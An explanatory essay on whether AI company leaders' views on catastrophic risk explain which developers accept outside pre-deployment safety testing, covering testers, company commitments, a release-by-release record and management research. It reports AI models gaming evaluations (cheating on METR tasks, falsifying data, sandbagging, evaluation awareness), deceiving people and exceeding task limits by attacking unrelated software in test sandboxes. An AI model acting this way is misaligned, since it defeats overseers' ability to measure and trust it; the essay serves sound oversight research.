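# Do AI company leaders' views on risk explain which companies accept outside safety testing?

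## What outside testing is and who in a company decides on it

Elon Musk has warned of an AI catastrophe for more than a decade, but critics have faulted xAI, the AI company he founded, for how little outside testing its models get. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's best-known scientist, mocked such fears, but Meta has since brought in outside testers before a major launch.

Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they build AI models at or near the highest level of general ability. In external pre-deployment testing, people outside the developer test such a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. The most serious danger is catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through misuse or through what the system does on its own. Developers test for this themselves and report the results in a system card,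 a document published with a new model that describes its tests, limits and safeguards. The argument for adding outside testers is the same as the argument for auditors in any industry. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak said that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### How a test runs

An outside test starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models. No payment depends on the result, and some assessors turn the money down.

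Next the developer grants access, and the amount it grants limits what the test can find. If the version meant for the public refuses to discuss pathogens, a tester with only that version can't tell whether the model could help make one. Developers therefore sometimes supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers in biology and cybersecurity versions with and without safeguards. It gave several other testers the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. Reading that text can expose sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose because it has detected a test.

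Giving testers deep access also carries risks. After incidents during outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI began reviewing in 2026 how it agrees on the scope of such work and how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. A company that grants less access than a tester wants may therefore have a sound security reason, or may be using security as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

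The testing itself can be messy. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI had supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure, if cheating counted as success. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate was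 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside assessment can depend in good part on the company's own evidence.

The findings go to the developer first. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its system cards usually include a summary of the findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that it publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator and keeps "the final say" over what a system card contains.

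The results of outside testing may or may not be published, and testers with the deepest access tend to have the least freedom to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But METR also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the outputs of any unreleased version of a model are confidential. A version with its safeguards removed is normally never released to the public, so the developer can keep control of findings from it long after launch, although one excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years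 for anything that isn't a trade secret.

### Who the testers are

Among outside testers, government bodies can see the most. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026, when three more companies signed, it had completed over 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Officials can in principle check a model against weapons knowledge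 that the company's own staff aren't cleared to see.

Governments have made only some of this work public. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test whose findings the American and British institutes published in December 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that by November 2026 the American body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

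The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also a government body, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff have said that Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public tooling and details of safeguards. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. That access may be fragile. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether the unpublished American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

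Private evaluators are non-government organisations that test models for developers. They see what the contract gives them and, before release, publish what the developer clears. Three names recur:

- METR lives on donations. In METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* it states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access and usage credits.
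- Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims. It tested a Meta model in 2026 and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is under test) that it had seen, a result Meta printed in the abstract of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.
- Irregular is a security company that assesses models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI cleared its report on GPT-5 for publication.

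METR's list of reports also includes DeepSeek and Qwen models, marked "no company involvement". Anyone can test a model once it is public, so such a test is not evidence that the developer was willing to have it tested. Access before release is evidence of willingness, because only the developer can give it.

Developers also recruit experts individually. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its flaws), who together spoke 45 languages, according to the company's submission to the OECD. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried out their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice. These experts may see a very permissive version of the model, but the company designs the exercise and publishes the results in its own system card. Of the three kinds of tester,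 they are the easiest for a developer to bring in and the least likely to be able to embarrass it.

OpenAI also counts outside review of its own tests as outside assessment. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone could download and retrain, it ran worst-case experiments and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. Their comments changed the final procedure. The review was a useful check, but it wasn't external testing in the strict sense because OpenAI ran the experiments itself.

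### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Most of the large developers have publicly promised some outside testing. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which launched that month, was not among them. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the seven agreed to internal and external red-teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases within scope, and to publish the safety evaluations they conducted.

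The 2023 White House agreement covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a company releasing a model slightly behind the leading ones. It also did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account, as PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given UK AISI the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

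The next month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI. The signatories endorsed external red-teaming as current best practice. The wording on outside evaluation, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is much looser. Companies should consider results from independent evaluators and home governments "as appropriate". They should also explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risk, which a company could do by explaining that none take part.

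California has since put a similar duty into law. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties and to disclose, with each new frontier model, how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators would meet the disclosure requirement by saying so.

Meta's and xAI's signatures therefore reveal little about their practice, and the decision to test remains with people inside each company.

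### Who can order or refuse a test

Company policies rarely treat outside testing as a separate decision. They specify who decides whether to release a model, and those decision-makers may ask for an outside test. The policies collected in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) give this power to quite different people. At the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Amazon's senior leadership makes a "go/no-go decision", and at Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions informed by internal reviews, and the board approves changes to the policy itself. For Meta's Muse Spark, the key decision-makers on risk thresholds were the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The accountability passage that METR reproduces from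 xAI's framework provides for "risk owners" but doesn't specify who approves a release.

The clauses on outsiders leave companies plenty of discretion. OpenAI will work with third parties if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Meta involves external experts "where appropriate". Anthropic commits to seeking outside expert input while it develops and conducts its assessments, but makes this optional before the final decision.

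A safety team typically proposes and arranges a test, but it needs someone senior to approve access to an unreleased model and lawyers to approve the terms. A board can demand a test, but a founder with voting control can replace the board. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both have roughly that kind of control. A leader can also prevent a test without forbidding it, by setting a launch date only a few days after the model is finished.

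The relevant opinions are those of the people who decide on releases. A chief scientist may be the company's most quoted person on AI risk and have no say over what it releases. But Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on releases to its chief scientist, so one can't tell from the title alone who decides. LeCun's jokes about doomsday are evidence about Meta's testing only to the extent that he, or people who agreed with him, decided on releases.

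### Belief or incentive

According to the belief account, one of two competing explanations for the pattern, leaders' opinions about catastrophic risk decide whether a company seeks outside testing. A leader who thinks a model might help kill millions wants outsiders to check it, while one who finds the idea silly sees testing as a delay and a leak risk. If this is right, a company's use of outside testing should follow the views of whoever has authority over releases, and should change when that person is replaced or changes their mind.

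On the incentive account, expected gains and penalties determine whether a company accepts outside testing, whatever its leaders believe. One such gain is regulatory pre-emption, where a company acts voluntarily so that lawmakers see less reason to impose a stricter rule. Another is government partnership, where testing with a state body is part of a wider relationship that can bring contracts, access or goodwill. If this account is right, companies should be more likely to accept testing when laws are pending or political pressure is high, and a change of leader should matter little if the pressures stay the same.

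A single act of cooperation rarely shows whether a leader's beliefs or interests led to it. When xAI signed the Seoul commitments, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks welcomed them as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", but a company hoping to avoid regulation could have signed the same commitments to show that none was needed. The informative cases are those where a leader who is worried about AI risk has little to gain from letting testers in, or an unworried leader has a lot to gain.

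## Which companies have used outside testers

Both accounts have to predict which developers let outsiders examine a model before launch and how much those outsiders could learn. This access varies between releases, even within a company, so the comparison has to be made release by release.

### Four questions about each release

1. Did anyone outside the developer have access to the model before launch?
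2. Was that outsider a government body, a private evaluator or both?
3. Did the tests cover loss of control as well as misuse?
4. Did anyone publish the results, and was it the developer or the tester?

Misuse tests measure how much a model would help a person who wants to cause harm, for example by building a weapon. Loss-of-control tests check whether the model, unasked, deceives people, sabotages work or goes beyond the limits of its task. They also check whether it could automate AI research, because AI development might then move too fast for people to supervise. Hacking tests could fit either category, so they count as misuse here unless the tester was checking whether the model would attack something it had no permission to attack.

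A "yes" requires evidence of an actual test. An agreement to test isn't enough, because a company can sign one and never hand over a model. A "no" also requires evidence, such as a report that the company left a tester out. Every other case is "not established", which means the company may still have used outside testers and may even have documented it somewhere.

Counting a model as untested because its system card mentions no outside testing would produce errors. Governments publish only some of their tests, so a model may have gone through one that neither the developer nor the government has made public. A model may also have no card at launch, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, weeks before publishing its model card.

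### OpenAI

OpenAI has the fullest public record. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's safety policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI and Apollo Research tested the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Irregular tested its hacking ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested its abilities in biology, and four private red-teaming organisations tried to break its safeguards.

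UK AISI tested Astra for loss of control by giving it hard hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. In some runs Astra attacked software unrelated to the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers who would have to accept it. It behaved like this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, and UK AISI could not say how far this affected its actions. OpenAI published this unflattering finding with the launch.

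The most alarming result, though, came from OpenAI's own tests rather than the outside ones. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts ran longer exercises, in which Astra developed working attacks on a widely used browser and on the core of an operating system. OpenAI judged the model Critical, but someone with only Irregular's results might have rated it lower.

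SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes its tests of the model before OpenAI launched it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. One test asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public probably would not have encountered the weakness directly. But filters can fail, and SecureBio's findings led OpenAI to change the model itself before launch. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release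 and published a summary on 2 December.

UK AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), puts the institute's results under the heading "Misaligned!" The card also includes an exploratory evaluation from Sequitur Research, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check its work (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

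On 1 December UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a hacking test of both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The publication date doesn't show whether UK AISI had access before launch, because a test published after launch may have started before it. The two models' system cards do show this.

Before Astra, OpenAI included outside tests for GPT-5.6. UK AISI tested the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and Apollo tested it for sandbagging.

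### Anthropic

Anthropic's record is strong but changed during 2026. In June it released one new model in two forms, according to its system card. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. UK AISI and METR both tested Mythos 5, and METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

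In September Anthropic released the 5.1 versions. METR tested again, and Anthropic said the findings were consistent with its own view that the model remained well below the level of its human researchers and engineers. UK AISI, however, got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the institute had missed pre-release evaluations of Anthropic models, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported the same. The British government has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

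It is unclear why Anthropic withheld its latest model from UK AISI before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos 5 even though it had restricted that model to selected US organisations after a US government review, so a restriction to American users doesn't by itself explain the change. A month before the 5.1 reports, Anthropic acknowledged an incident in security testing, to which failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had both contributed. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, which may have kept UK AISI from testing the new model.

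The timing was unfortunate because Anthropic had just produced results that outsiders would want to check. In its own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour.

Dario Amodei ran Anthropic in both June and September, so a change of leader can't explain the difference between the two releases. Access can change quickly under the same leader. Leaders' views on risk could still explain access, since a leader who fears catastrophe might have a safety reason to pause risky tests.

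Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that testers found the models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. These testers were early users commenting on the models' prose, not safety evaluators, so their feedback doesn't count as outside safety testing. It is not established whether UK AISI regained its access.

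### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind has used both government and private outside testers. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google said it had given UK AISI early access and had obtained independent assessments from firms including Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. This statement clearly confirms outside access, although it comes from the developer. Earlier that year, after Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul.

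The 2026 evidence on Google DeepMind is mostly an agreement it signed with CAISI in May, alongside Microsoft and xAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations isn't broken down by company. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it reached that total, so the figure doesn't show that it had evaluated models from any of the three new signatories.

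Microsoft is hard to classify because it sells access to OpenAI's models as well as building its own. The tests that OpenAI arranged for GPT-6 Astra don't show whether Microsoft would let outsiders test its own models. Microsoft has a safety policy that covers weapons, hacking and advanced autonomy, including automated AI research, and rates each capability at one of four risk levels. No outside test of a Microsoft model before launch has been confirmed, so the company's CAISI agreement is the main public sign that it is willing to accept one.

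In its December 2024 report on its first Nova models, Amazon said that outside firms had red-teamed them. This was ordinary contract work, and Amazon published the results itself. Amazon's safety policy covers automated AI research as well as weapons and hacking, but the policy doesn't show that outsiders tested for these risks.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

In 2024, Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety policy. When METR compared the published policies in December 2025, it found twelve, none of them Mistral's. No government or private evaluator is known to have tested a Mistral model for catastrophic risks before launch.

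DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were also missing from METR's twelve. Outsiders have tested Chinese models, but typically after release and without the developer's help. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, using weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that it had downloaded. It found that agents built on the most secure of the three were on average twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions. Because DeepSeek had no choice about being tested, the evaluation doesn't count towards its record of accepting outside testing.

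Open weights make it easier to test a model after launch, but they also make testing before launch more valuable, because a developer can't recall copies of weights it has published. OpenAI could repair GPT-6.2 Astra when SecureBio found a fault, and it could do the same after launch for a model that runs on its own servers.

Chinese developers face one kind of outside check before launch. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, were reviewing models from companies including Alibaba and Moonshot, with a focus on politically sensitive answers. These reviews don't count as safety testing here because they check whether a chatbot follows the party line, not whether it has dangerous abilities. Counting every government review would rank these companies above Microsoft. The reviews are also compulsory, so they would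 reveal little about what the companies' leaders believe.

### The record in one table

In the table, "both" means a government body and a private evaluator. The entries for Meta and xAI are summaries.

| Company and release | Outside access before launch | Type of tester | Loss of control covered | Who published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 2026) | Yes | Both | Yes | OpenAI and SecureBio |
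| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Yes | Both | Yes | OpenAI and SecureBio |
| Anthropic, Claude 5.2 models (Nov 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic, Claude 5.1 models (Sept 2026) | Yes | Private; UK AISI left out | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 models (June 2026) | Yes | Both | Yes | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 releases | Not established; CAISI agreement | Not established | Not established | Not established |
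| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | Yes | Both | Not established | Google named the testers |
| Microsoft, own models | Not established; CAISI agreement | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon, 2026 releases | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon, first Nova models (Dec 2024) | Yes | Private | Not established | Amazon |
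| Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek | Not established; tests after release | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Moonshot | Not established; state content review | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Alibaba | Not established; state content review | Not established | Not established | Not established |
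| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Yes | Private | Yes | Meta |
| xAI | Not established; CAISI agreement | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The table has fewer blanks for OpenAI and Anthropic than for other companies. Both publish long system cards and work with evaluators who also publish, so their tests are easy to find. A company that tested just as much but wrote less about it would appear to test less. OpenAI and Anthropic probably do use outside testers more than the rest, given how often named evaluators report working with them, but the table can't show how much more.

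### What a "yes" can hide

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, including two with fast access to a version that showed its chain of thought. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The test still counts as a "yes" in the table.

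The version a tester sees can also differ from the one the public gets. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI said it had since fixed a problem with the safeguards. The institute could not run the tests needed to check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. SecureBio had a better arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra because it received the updated versions and had another week with them.

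Outside testers may also have less information than the developer's own staff. The four organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards could see which stage of the system had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. They found no jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's internal red-teamers, who could often also read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block. The outside testers may have found no serious jailbreak because the safeguards were strong or because they had less information.

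A report published under the tester's own name is not necessarily independent. In 2025, METR's report on GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval, as did its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What independent scorecards find

Several groups have scored AI companies more systematically, though none measures quite the same thing as the four questions above. The closest is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. External safety testing before deployment is one of the indicators under risk assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai got Ds, and Alibaba a D-.

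This ranking roughly matches the testing record, with the same three companies at the top. But the overall grade also depends on factors such as governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI, which come close to measuring what leaders believe. Using the grade as the outcome would therefore bias the comparison towards finding that leaders' beliefs explain which companies accept testing. The edition also omitted Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot.

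The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest with 14. The index is a poor measure of safety testing. IBM leads it without competing at the frontier, and a company could let several evaluators test a dangerous model while disclosing little about its training data.

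*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) comes closest to an audit of companies' promises. It scores sixteen companies against a detailed rubric for the White House commitments, using only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Undisclosed tests earn no credit, so the scores are a poor guide to which companies let testers in, though they are a reasonable way to judge whether companies kept a promise to publish. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, took a similar approach in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares Anthropic's June 2026 system card with cards from OpenAI and Google. The analysis aimed to assess the reporting, not the models.

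Written policies are even less useful for telling companies apart. METR compared twelve policies and found that all of them, including those of xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, had some provision for accountability, a category that includes outside oversight. The policies differed more on practical matters. Nine covered when and how often to run evaluations, while those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA did not.

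## The case that leaders' beliefs decide

If leaders' beliefs decide which companies accept outside safety testing, a leader's view of AI risk must lead, through several steps, to an outside evaluator examining an unreleased model.

Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a real chance that a model now in training could help someone kill millions of people, or could escape human control. That leader will hire people who take the danger seriously, give them a budget for computing power and a say over releases, and accept a delay when they report a problem a week before launch. But the company's test designers share tools and assumptions with the people who built the model, so both groups may have overlooked the same flaw. A leader who fears catastrophe has the strongest reason to worry about this, and so invites outsiders to look for flaws the company missed. If the chief executive doesn't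 have that fear, nobody senior presses for an outside test.

Hiring may matter less than it seems. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, studied 823 American firms over 21 years and concluded that political views in top management teams shift mainly because colleagues influence one another. If worries about AI spread the same way, executives who were unworried when hired could come to share the leader's concern.

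Ordinary employees' beliefs may matter too. *Red, blue, and purple firms* used the political donations of staff at Fortune 500 companies to predict advances in corporate social responsibility, meaning what a company voluntarily does for people other than its shareholders. The link appeared stronger in firms that depend heavily on skilled staff, as AI developers do. This complicates the case that leaders' beliefs decide. If a leader brings in testers because the researchers would otherwise quit, the researchers' beliefs are driving the decision, and the leader is responding to an incentive.

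### Why founder control should strengthen the effect

The academic version of the belief account is upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance. According to the theory, executives interpret situations through their own experience, values and personality, which a later encyclopedia entry, *Upper Echelons Theory*, calls "highly personalized lenses". Two executives could therefore interpret the same ambiguous test result differently, one as a warning and the other as noise.

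The theory depends on managerial discretion, which is an executive's freedom to choose. Who runs a company hardly matters when law, custom or a shortage of money dictates what it does. Executives have plenty of discretion over outside testing because the promises and policies that cover it are loosely worded. A founder with voting control also has more discretion than a hired chief executive whom the board can dismiss.

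Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested one consequence of this idea, that results should vary more when a chief executive dominates decisions. When several executives have to agree, they tend to compromise, and extreme opinions cancel out. A dominant chief executive can act on an extreme opinion, good or bad. The study covered 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999 and measured how far each firm's monthly stock return differed from the return predicted by the overall market's movement. The average gap was 6.5 percentage points. It was 1.2 points wider, or almost a fifth, when the chief executive was a founder, after controls for the firm's age, size and industry.

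Stock returns are very different from safety testing, but the same logic applies. Founder control should push companies towards both extremes of testing, not just towards more of it, because a founder who is worried about risk should test more than a committee would and an unworried one should test less.

Some leaders' politics also influence their companies more than others' do. *Outsized Influence*, from the Foster School of Business, describes a study in which trained raters watched interviews with more than 300 Fortune 500 chief executives and scored their personalities. Extroverts' politics had a stronger influence on what their companies did. Narcissism had the same effect for liberals, but the researchers found no significant effect for conservatives. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, give a theoretical reason to expect large differences between leaders in a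 field like AI. In their model, managers in complex environments focus their limited attention in ways that amplify small initial differences in expertise, so similar firms can end up behaving very differently.

### How much managers matter

*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) is the best-known attempt to measure the influence of individual managers. This influence is hard to separate from the company's own, because if a cautious firm has a cautious boss, either could be the source of the caution. Bertrand and Schoar therefore followed just over 500 top managers who had each worked at two or more firms, for at least three years at each, in a sample of about 600 firms. They first accounted for the year, each firm's lasting habits and its changing finances, then measured how much more of the firms' behavior they could explain by knowing who the managers were.

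On average, the managers' identities raised the share of variation explained by more than four percentage points. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, and from 78% to 83% for research spending. Bertrand and Schoar also checked the timing by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. The resemblance between the two firms' policies almost disappeared, which suggests that policies changed after the manager arrived. But boards don't choose managers at random, so Bertrand and Schoar said they weren't estimating managers' causal effect on firms.

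Later researchers have criticized this method. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied chief executives who left for reasons outside the firm's control, such as death or illness. If each leader had a personal style, policy should have changed unusually often after these departures, and it didn't. Large changes did follow other departures, where the board may have wanted a new direction and hired someone to pursue it. Fee and colleagues don't conclude that leaders are interchangeable, because the changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. But when a company changes course under a new leader, the decision to change may have come before the leader was hired.

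In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate Bertrand and Schoar's results and mostly got weaker ones. When they randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked, the results were generally as strong as those from the real data. Much of the apparent influence of managers may therefore be a statistical artefact.

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is a closer parallel to outside testing than acquisitions are, because a company can usually decline to do it. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) also came closer to measuring beliefs. It used the political donations of 249 chief executives over the ten years before each took the job, so the measure couldn't simply reflect what the job required. Firms with liberal chief executives made greater advances in CSR than firms with conservative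 ones, and the difference was larger when the chief executive had more power, as the argument about discretion predicts. Other studies have not found that a chief executive's politics predict CSR, so the result is not settled. The effect of values may also be small. In Li, Tosun and Eshraghi's study of S&P 500 companies, an increase of one standard deviation in an index of the chief executive's values went with a rise of only about 2% in the company's score for environmental, social and governance performance.

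Estimates of a chief executive's total influence on CSR are much larger, but they depend heavily on the method. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone's *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?* (2022) puts it at about 30% of all variation between firms and years. Its main method compares each chief executive with the conditions inherited from the predecessor, and so attributes to the new one much of what changed afterwards. A method like Bertrand and Schoar's, which counts only effects that follow a leader from one firm to another, gave 6.8%, though that sample had just 48 leaders who had moved. Other standard methods gave between 12.7% and 22.3%.

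Wernicke and colleagues also partly answer Fee's objection. They repeated their main analysis on 359 changes of chief executive that followed a death, a health problem or an ordinary retirement, and still got 26.9%. The influence was greater in industries where managers have more discretion, at 32.7% compared with 27.0%. But these percentages cover everything that set one chief executive's years apart, including a scandal or a new campaign against the company, and beliefs are only part of that. Even the highest estimate leaves about 70% of the variation to other causes or to chance. These results suggest that leaders influence voluntary conduct, and more so when they have more discretion, but they fall well short of showing that leaders' beliefs decide it.

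### When a test is worth its cost

The belief account also needs a reason why a worried leader would pay for a test. A simple rule is to test if

(chance the model is dangerous) × (chance outsiders find what insiders missed) × (harm the leader counts) > cost of the test.

Suppose a test costs $25 million, including the cost of delay, and outsiders have a 10% chance of finding a danger that the company's staff missed. A leader who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous should test if the harm would exceed $25 billion, while one who puts the chance at 0.01% should test only if the harm would exceed $2.5 trillion. These figures and the others below are illustrative.

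| Chance the model is dangerous | Chance outsiders find what insiders missed | Harm needed to justify the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | $25 billion |
| 0.01% | 10% | $2.5 trillion |
| 1% | 0.1% | $2.5 trillion |

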